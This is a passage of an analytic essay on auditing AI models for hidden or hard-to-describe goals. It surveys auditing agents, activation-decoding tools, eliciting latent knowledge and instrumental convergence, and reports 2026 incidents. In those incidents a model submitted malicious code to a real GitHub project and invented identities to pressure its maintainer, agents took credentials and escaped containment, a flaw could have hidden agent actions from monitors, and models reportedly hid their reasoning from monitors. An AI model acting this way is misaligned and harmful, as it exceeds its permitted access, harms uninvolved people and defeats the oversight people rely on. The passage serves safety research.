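Such documents helped the auditors a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task relied crucially on access to the training data. In their experiments with automated auditors, an agent that could search only the text from the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages and mostly looked there.

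### A preference that leaves no trace in the data

A search of the training data can fail to reveal even a simple preference that a model has acquired. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an example, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called *subliminal learning*. The experimenters told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's obsession and could name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

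The experimenters could reveal the model's love of cats with a single question because they had chosen the trait and knew what to ask. An auditor who had only the training data would have found long lists of numbers, and a search for "cat" would have returned nothing. If a preference this easy to name can pass through numbers, one without a name presumably can too, and then neither the data nor any obvious question would expose it.

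It is unclear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT‑4o and the GPT‑4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works in detail, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the models that showed the effect most reliably. If the explanation is correct, auditors have less reason to worry about models whose developers train every parameter.

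### Automated auditors

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have built AI agents to run audits. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 post by Trenton Bricken and others, describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found the "spiritual bliss" pattern in Claude, which nobody had planted. Another agent investigated the model with the hidden objective, and an unofficial summary of the post gives its success rate as 13%.

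Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They chose 14 behaviours, among them flattering users, opposing AI regulation and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways and then trained the model in two ways not to confess, which made 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten captured the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool:

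| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

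The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Half of the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents that described it, and the other half from conversations that demonstrated it. For models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, the success rate averaged 51.3% across tools and reached 86.6% when the model was made to continue raw text. For models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

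So the audits worked best when the model had read an English description of its own behaviour, though the weaker training against confession also made models easier to audit. This is a bad sign for auditing goals that arise by accident. Such goals are more like those learned from demonstrations, because training rewards certain answers without describing the motive behind them.

The agents sometimes had good evidence of a behaviour that takes one line to describe and still could not name it in ten guesses. One planted behaviour was to write the expected test results directly into a program. Using a tool that reads the model's internal features, the agent found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew peppier as a conversation continued. Agents read summaries describing its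 rising enthusiasm and concluded that it was sycophantic.

### Turning activations into text

An auditor might hope to read a goal directly from the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Several recent tools translate activations into English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A program inserts the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, and a question follows. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, such as what text came just before or what instructions the other model had received. *LatentQA* describes a similar decoder trained on generated questions and answers.

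*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends activation oracles for complex, open-ended questions but reports that they still hallucinate frequently. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle also needs a question, so the auditor must already have some idea of what to ask.

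The *natural language autoencoder* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not need one. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a passage of text z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training makes this error as small as possible:

error = ‖h − rebuilt activation(z)‖²

The researchers report that, for the tools they tested, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. Anthropic explains that the method is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Researchers can instead check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

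With this tool, automated auditors could identify the hidden objective without seeing any of the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably let them do. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the tool to the response and found text describing the habit as a known bias of reward models. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditors found. It mainly helped them name the objective, which is the hardest part of an audit. But the tool could reveal the name because the model had been trained on the synthetic documents, which described reward model biases.

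The tool may not do as well with an inscrutable goal. Its training rewards text from which a second model can rebuild the activation, whether or not people can understand that text. The researchers kept the text readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries. In early experiments without this stage, some runs produced garbled text that was useless to people, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. The finished tools do seem to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing it or translating it into French did little harm. But an ordinary passage of a few hundred words may not have room to describe a preference spread over a thousand small features. Such a preference could lie in the 20–40% of variation that the text fails to capture.

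The text also often contains invented details, such as a quotation that does not appear in the model's input, though the general theme is usually right. The researchers therefore trust a claim more if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the input against the original, but they have no such check for claims about the model's goals.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested what these descriptions add. In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small model, had to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better from the tool's descriptions of its own activations than from the essays themselves, so the descriptions contained information the model could not otherwise report. The results were less encouraging for confirming a goal. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several tools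 of this kind predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone did. In their own experiments, improving the tool did not make it better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. If so, an auditor who found a plausible goal in the descriptions would still have to test it by watching what the model does.

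### Goals that nobody wrote

Researchers wrote the planted goals in these audits in English. In AuditBench, each behaviour fits on one line, such as "Gets drastically more peppy as conversations progress". Scoring also relies on a written answer, which a judge compares with the agent's guesses. A success rate of 58% is therefore some evidence of how well the agent finds goals that a person could have written down, but very little evidence of how well it finds any others.

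Failures are more informative than successes, because an agent that cannot recognise rising pep is unlikely to do better with a goal that takes forty thousand words to describe. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely, because this kind of narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of what a network represents.

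It should be possible to build a test goal that nobody wrote. One could start with two graders, since Christian and colleagues found that publicly available graders rank the same answers very differently. After putting their scores on the same scale, take the difference:

d(answer) = score from grader 1 − score from grader 2

Because d comes from accidents in the training of two ordinary graders, not from anyone's choice, it may resemble the grading mistakes that a real assistant would learn from. Researchers could measure every feature they can name in the answers, such as length, warmth and use of lists, and subtract the part of d that those features predict. They would then train a model to prefer answers for which the remainder is high.

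Before the audit, the researchers would have to check that the model had learned this goal, by seeing whether its choices between new answers followed the remainder. They would also have to check that the goal is hard to describe. They could do this as in the experiment proposed for game-playing agents, where some people describe an agent's choices and others use the description to predict new ones. If those predictions were good, the goal would be legible and the researchers would have to try another pair of graders.

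Because some of the planted goals would have no correct written description, the auditors could instead examine a mixed set of models and say which ones had an extra goal. Some models should have no planted goal, and others should have a goal that can be stated in one line, planted in the same way and with the same strength as the goals that can't be described. If auditors detected, say, 80% of both kinds of planted goal but predicted new choices only for the one-line goals, the difficulty would lie in naming the goal. If they detected the one-line goals and missed the others, even noticing a goal would depend on having a description of it.

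This test would still be artificial. A model trained to prefer certain answers may have only a preference about text and make no plans to satisfy it. It might also learn a simpler approximation of the remainder, so the researchers would have to measure what it had learned instead of assuming that the training worked.

### What a person would have believed

Training a better translator has its own difficulty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The AI's internal state may contain information about the tampering even when the video does not show it. The problem is how to train the AI to report such information.

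Suppose that the cameras are guarding a diamond. People could train a *reporter*, a second program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on situations simple enough for them to know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A *direct translator* finds what the AI knows about the diamond and puts it into words.
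- A *human simulator* works out what a person would see on the video and gives the answer that this person would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever the person is right, so the training examples can't distinguish them. But if a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

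Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. If people got 20 of 10,000 questions wrong, a perfect direct translator would be marked wrong on those 20 and a perfect human simulator on none, so training would slightly favour the reporter that repeats human errors. The simulator may also be simpler, because predicting how a person would interpret a video could be easier than translating everything the AI knows.

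Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses several attempts to solve the problem and gives a counterexample to each. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the AI's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many situations consistent with what the person saw. Its answers would vary a lot without giving people any information about the diamond. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this random version is also simpler and faster than translating.

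The same thing could happen to a reporter that explains motives. If people trained it on their own explanations of an assistant's choices, it might learn to say "the assistant thought users would like this" whenever a person would have given that explanation. The auditor would then get back her own hypothesis, and the model's internal state would seem to confirm it.

When a goal is inscrutable, the question "What does this assistant want?" may have no plain answer in English, unlike "Is the diamond there?" But even a direct translator with no name for the goal could answer narrower questions, such as whether a wish for approval had determined a particular choice. If it honestly answered no each time, the auditor would learn that her hypothesis was wrong, but she wouldn't have a better one.

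### The part of a model that it can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides some direct evidence about how much of a model's internal activity it can report. The paper introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which finds, for each token in a model's vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later. This effect is averaged over a thousand prompts so that the lens picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, not what it happens to output in one context.

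The researchers then split the representation of a concept into a verbalizable part, made of these directions, and a remainder. The verbalizable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation but had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item, such as a sport, and the researchers tried to replace it with another. Swapping the verbalizable part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

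The verbalizable part also matters for reasoning. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens even though the model never says it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In 90 problems with an unspoken step like this, swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer in the intended way 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the verbalizable part fixed.

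Other tasks hardly depend on the verbalizable part. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another task, a model broke its lines at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens. Anthropic says the verbalizable part is not involved in most of what a language model does.

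These results leave open which kind of task pursuing an accidental goal would resemble. An assistant that favours a bundle of text features might do so as automatically as it keeps writing in Spanish, and the goal could then shape every sentence without appearing in the lens. The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can only show concepts for which the model has a word or part of a word, though the researchers have tried extending it to longer phrases. They could tell that line width was missing from the lens because they knew to look for it, but nobody would know what to look for if the goal had no name.

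An auditor who finds no goal in the lens also cannot conclude that the model has none. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped small numbers, the model's answers often did not change. They could not tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the verbalizable part or represents them inside it in a way that does not match the lens. The lens could miss a goal for either reason.

The findings are more encouraging for goals that require planning. If multi-step reasoning depends mostly on verbalizable concepts, we might still be able to detect a model's plan when we can't describe its goal. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that were not explicit in the model's output. Signs like these could appear whatever the final goal was.

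### Choices that the best hypothesis does not explain

An auditor can also estimate how much of a model's behaviour her description leaves out by comparing how well it predicts the model's choices with how consistently the model repeats them. In an invented example, she has a model choose between two drafts 1,000 times, with a different pair each time. Her best hypothesis in English is that it picks the draft users would like better, and this predicts 91% of its choices. When she asks every question again in the same words, the model repeats its earlier choice 97% of the time, six points more often than her hypothesis predicted it.

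The 97% is a rough ceiling on how well any description could do, because nobody can predict choices that are random. The exact ceiling depends on where the randomness lies. If the model had a favourite in every pair and picked it 98.5% of the time, it would repeat itself at a rate of

0.985² + 0.015² ≈ 0.97

and someone who knew all its favourites would predict 98.5% of its choices. If it instead had a fixed choice in 94% of pairs and tossed a coin in the other 6%, it would also repeat itself 97% of the time, but nobody could predict more than 97%. These are the extreme cases, so her hypothesis falls short of the best possible prediction by between 6 and 7.5 points.

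With 1,000 pairs, chance could move the six-point gap by about two points either way, so the gap is probably real. With 100 pairs, chance could move it by about 6.5 points, so there might be no gap at all. The gap also depends on how much randomness the auditor allows in the model's answers. If she allowed none, the model would repeat itself almost every time, and the gap would grow to about nine points without any change in the model's goal.

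A real gap shows that her hypothesis misses something that systematically affects the model's choices. This need not be a goal. The model might prefer whichever draft comes first when two are close, or it might aim to please users but be wrong about what they like. She could check the first possibility by swapping the order of the drafts and rewording the question. If the model then repeated its choice only 92% of the time, much of the gap would probably have come from order and wording.

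The gap also doesn't show that the missing pattern is inscrutable, since the auditor may just not have thought of the right words. She would have some evidence that the pattern is hard to describe if a second network trained on the model's choices predicted 97% of new ones, while even the longest descriptions written by other people predicted only about 91%. That evidence would apply only to these drafts and these people.

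The size of the gap is a poor measure of how far the model's goal differs from her hypothesis. Suppose an assistant seeking approval and one pursuing the bundle of text features would make the same choice in 900 of the 1,000 pairs. If 60 of her wrong predictions fall among the other 100, her hypothesis does worse than a coin toss on the only pairs that could distinguish the two goals. If her wrong predictions all involved drafts that hardly differ, they would matter much less. She has to check which choices she got wrong, and then write new pairs in which the two goals would lead to different choices.

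## Warning signs, and what their absence shows

Developers cannot audit every system closely, and an auditor who suspects a wrong goal may fail to identify it. People will therefore often judge a system by whether it has done anything alarming so far. How much a clean record should reassure them depends on which wrong goals would have caused a visible failure by now. A legible proxy goal should usually cause small failures that people recognise, but an inscrutable goal might cause only odd behaviour that engineers dismiss as error, or nothing visible at all.

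### What each kind of goal would look like early on

An assistant that seeks approval will eventually flatter someone, and people can recognize flattery. This does little harm while the assistant can only write text. If the company gives it a budget, it might buy favourable reviews, and if it runs the customer survey, it might leave out the unhappy customers. The harm grows with the assistant's abilities, but the explanation is the same, so anyone who understood the flattery could have predicted the later failures.

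*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how failures of this kind could continue for years without anyone stopping them. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods. An AI can learn to persuade voters by trying many messages and counting votes, but it cannot use this method to learn how to help them work out what kind of society they want. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime more easily than it can show that it has prevented crime. At first, people notice where a measure departs from what they care about, and they improve it. Later this work becomes too complicated, and they leave it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. In the policing example, the system then creates a false sense of security and hides its own failures. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they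 really will be getting richer for a while.

On this account, even a legible goal stops producing warnings once the system is good enough at controlling what people see. People would probably have some time to act before then. Christiano told readers of the essay that most plausible ways for an AI to corrupt its sensors pass through intermediate stages, with hints that a weaker AI could recognise. But in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. The hints would be easier to miss in such a world.

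An assistant that pursues the unnamed bundle of text features would show different signs, such as adding a pointless reassuring sentence to a legal notice. Engineers would probably treat each case as an ordinary bug. Even if they kept every report, they would find no common theme that could help them predict what the assistant would do with a budget.

The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that have a reason to give no warning signs. Some systems may seek influence, which for Christiano includes control of armies as well as persuasion. Like the schemers described earlier, they would do well in training to gain it. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrower target. But training changes systems gradually, and a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is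 sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If influence-seekers appear, they will make themselves useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war or a natural disaster might then set off such a failure.

One reader objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police one another. This seems a fair objection to the story's ending, but it gives no reason to expect earlier warnings.

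Hidden influence-seeking and inscrutable goals can occur separately. An AI could hide a goal as easy to understand as making paperclips, while an assistant with inscrutable preferences about text has no reason to hide anything if those preferences involve no planning. But a schemer's long-term goal can be almost anything, so it need not be one that people would recognise.

### Recognising the means without knowing the end

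Someone who doesn't know an AI's goal may still be able to identify what the AI would need to achieve it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them, even if their goals are harmless. Bostrom (2012) made a closely related claim in *The Superintelligent Will*, which he called the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

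Continued operation is one example, since an AI with plans for the future can usually do more to carry them out if it still exists. Another is keeping its goals unaltered, as the paperclip maximizer does. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also help with nearly any large project. Bostrom also discusses predicting a superintelligence's behavior by trusting that its designers gave it the goal they intended, or by knowing the human brain from which they copied it. Neither method helps if the goal is an accident of training, but convergent means let us predict something about an agent even when its final goal is almost entirely unknown. These predictions should become more reliable as agents become more intelligent, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice its reasons for pursuing these means.

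Suppose the assistant with the bundle of text features became capable of planning and wanted as much of its favourite text as possible. It would want servers and would want to avoid being switched off or retrained. Without knowing that the assistant cared about warmth and lists, the company could still watch for attempts to copy itself to another machine, obtain passwords, disable a monitor or tamper with training data.

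Unfortunately, the same behaviour also serves ordinary tasks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The model sought access, apparently to complete its assigned task, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face took credentials mainly to beat a scorer.

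A monitor should stop such an attack whatever the motive, but ordinary requests for resources are weak evidence of a hidden goal. If honest agents ask for extra access in 5% of their tasks and agents with a hidden goal do so in 20%, a request multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by four, which raises a 1% probability to about 4%. Keeping the access after finishing the task, or refusing a legitimate way of getting what the agent needed, would be much stronger evidence.

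Some goals may not lead to such behaviour. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. An assistant whose odd preferences concern only its next sentence also has no use for a second server. But even a modest goal can lead an AI to keep using resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking indefinitely.

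An AI might also accept changes to its goals. Bostrom suggests that it could adopt a new final goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of its goal that took a lot of storage and was unlikely to matter. An AI that doesn't resist retraining may therefore still have a goal that people would object to.

Monitoring is least informative when good behaviour is an AI's best way to achieve its goals. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to gain resources, or with rivals as powerful as themselves, may not find it worth the effort to seek more. For an AI in that position, the best way to gain influence may be to do its job well, as Christiano's influence-seekers do at first. Bostrom warns that an AI whose only aim was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate for a long time, then turn on people as soon as it expected that doing so would let it calculate more digits.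 He adds that we can predict the means an AI will seek but not the particular actions it will take to get them. A monitor that looks for stolen passwords might therefore miss a method nobody had thought of.

### How much a clean record should reassure

An example with invented numbers shows how a clean record changes the odds. Suppose that a developer thinks a new system has a 50% chance of being aligned, a 30% chance of having a legible proxy goal and a 20% chance of having an inscrutable goal. The system then goes through testing and early use without any misconduct that people recognise. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of each possibility:

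P(goal | clean record) = P(goal) × P(clean record | goal) ÷ P(clean record)

| Kind of system | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| Legible proxy goal | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Inscrutable goal | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.675, the overall chance of a clean record, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. The clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 30%, so the developer should be less worried overall. But inscrutable goals now make up 70% of the misalignment risk, up from 40%, so they should be a larger part of the remaining worry.

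The result depends heavily on the assumed chances of a clean record:

| Assumption | Clean record with a legible goal | Clean record with an inscrutable goal | Misaligned after a clean record | Inscrutable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.20 | 0.70 | 30% | 70% |
| Both kinds of goal cause visible failures | 0.20 | 0.20 | 17% | 40% |
| Both kinds usually stay hidden | 0.70 | 0.70 | 42% | 40% |
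| Legible goals stay hidden more often | 0.90 | 0.50 | 44% | 27% |
| Monitors miss half of all failures | 0.60 | 0.85 | 42% | 49% |

(In the last row, an aligned system's chance of a clean record also rises, to 0.975.) The inscrutable share grows only if inscrutable goals are more likely than legible ones to leave a clean record. This may be true of today's models, whose recognisable failures are common. It could be false for more capable systems. One that seeks approval would know what its reviewers object to, while one with a strange taste in text might keep producing oddities. The fourth row may therefore fit later systems better than the first row does.

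A longer clean record helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the 70% figure for inscrutable goals includes 60 systems in every 100 that hide strategically and will never fail a test, and that no system with a legible goal hides. As the record grows, every other misaligned system eventually gives itself away. If an aligned system's chance of a clean record stays at 0.95, the probability of misalignment falls towards

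(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 20%

and never goes below it. More tests of the same kind would not help, but a test that the hidden systems couldn't recognise might.

A record may also look clean because nobody searched the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search gave, but only about misconduct that involved the internet, since the scan would not have flagged something like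 an odd preference in a model's writing.

A visible failure doesn't prove misalignment either. In the original example, a failure would raise the probability of misalignment from 50% to 92%, because aligned systems have only a 5% chance of failing visibly. The 5% figure may be too low. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, and an aligned model that believed them could have done some of the same things. If aligned systems failed visibly 30% of the time, a failure would raise the probability of misalignment only to 67%.

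### Removing the cause or only the sign

When engineers see a failure, they usually train the system not to repeat it. For the flattering assistant, they might add conversations in which the user hopes for praise and the grader rewards candour. The assistant may stop wanting approval, or it may keep wanting it and learn to avoid flattery where it would be caught. Both outcomes earn the same reward and leave no further flattery on record.

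Christiano's worry about influence-seekers is an extreme form of this. If developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting influence. He compares efforts to suppress such systems to an immune system, and says they work only while the suppressor understands more than the systems it is suppressing. He also thinks people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and that without a clear warning they may not agree on an expensive response.

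But correction can remove the cause. Varying the coin's position largely did so in CoinRun, where the researchers had a dependable reward for the intended behaviour and the agent had no reason or ability to pretend.

The invented numbers above give a rough idea of how well retraining must work. Of all the systems, 30% are misaligned and fail visibly, 24% with legible goals and 6% with inscrutable ones. A developer who scrapped every failed system and trained new ones until one had a clean record would end up with a misaligned system 30% of the time. If the developer instead retrained each failed system until its record was clean, and retraining corrected the goal half the time, the risk would fall from 50% to 35%, which is still worse than scrapping. Retraining would have to correct the goal in more than about 68% of cases to be safer. But starting again can be very expensive, which gives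 companies a strong reason to retrain and hope the goal has been corrected.

Engineers could learn more by leaving some warning signs out of the retraining and testing for them afterward. If they think an assistant is seeking approval, they could retrain it on business plans, then test it on poems, medical worries and family quarrels. If it flattered users less in all of these areas, they would have some evidence that its goal had changed. But this method requires knowing which failures come from the same goal, and engineers don't know that when the goal is inscrutable. They could still hold back tests for convergent means, such as giving the system an unguarded chance to avoid retraining, but these would detect only goals that gave the system a reason to take that chance.

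### The pauses of 2026

Visible misconduct can lead a developer to halt work, as the incidents of summer 2026 show. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of the work in its research clusters, including runs in which a frontier model could execute code. It said that raising its security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it had also begun rewriting its main safety document.

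Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents involving its own models to poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier Anthropic system cards had described both issues. This is roughly how a legible failure should develop, since people notice and name small versions before a larger one occurs. It also shows that naming a failure does not prevent the next one. Anthropic has since temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

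OpenAI paused training a second time despite its first round of changes. On 20 September, one of its research models found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the open internet, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to this escape. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

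OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. According to its account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said the agents had not found a route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Separately, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security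 overhaul* (2026).

These repairs are mostly to containment. Effective containment stops a model whatever its goal, even if nobody can describe that goal. But the repairs are little evidence of whether the models' motives have changed. The agents in OpenAI's exercise were following instructions to escape, so the exercise measured their ability to escape rather than whether they would choose to.

In October Anthropic published a more direct test of models' choices, restarting them from a particular point in the transcript of the GitHub attack. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%, so the situation alone doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 often continued after repeated messages that its targets were real people with no part in the test. Repeating the replays on a retrained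 model would show whether the behaviour had gone, though a capable model might behave well because it recognised a famous incident.

OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT‑6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic has released Mythos 5.2 and still rates the risk from misalignment as low, and thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A week after OpenAI's release, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources and reported that many employees no longer thought the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some sources said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning entirely or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. They gave no figures, and outsiders can't check the claim. If it is true, investigators of the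 next incident may have the stolen credentials and the malicious code but no honest record of why the model acted.
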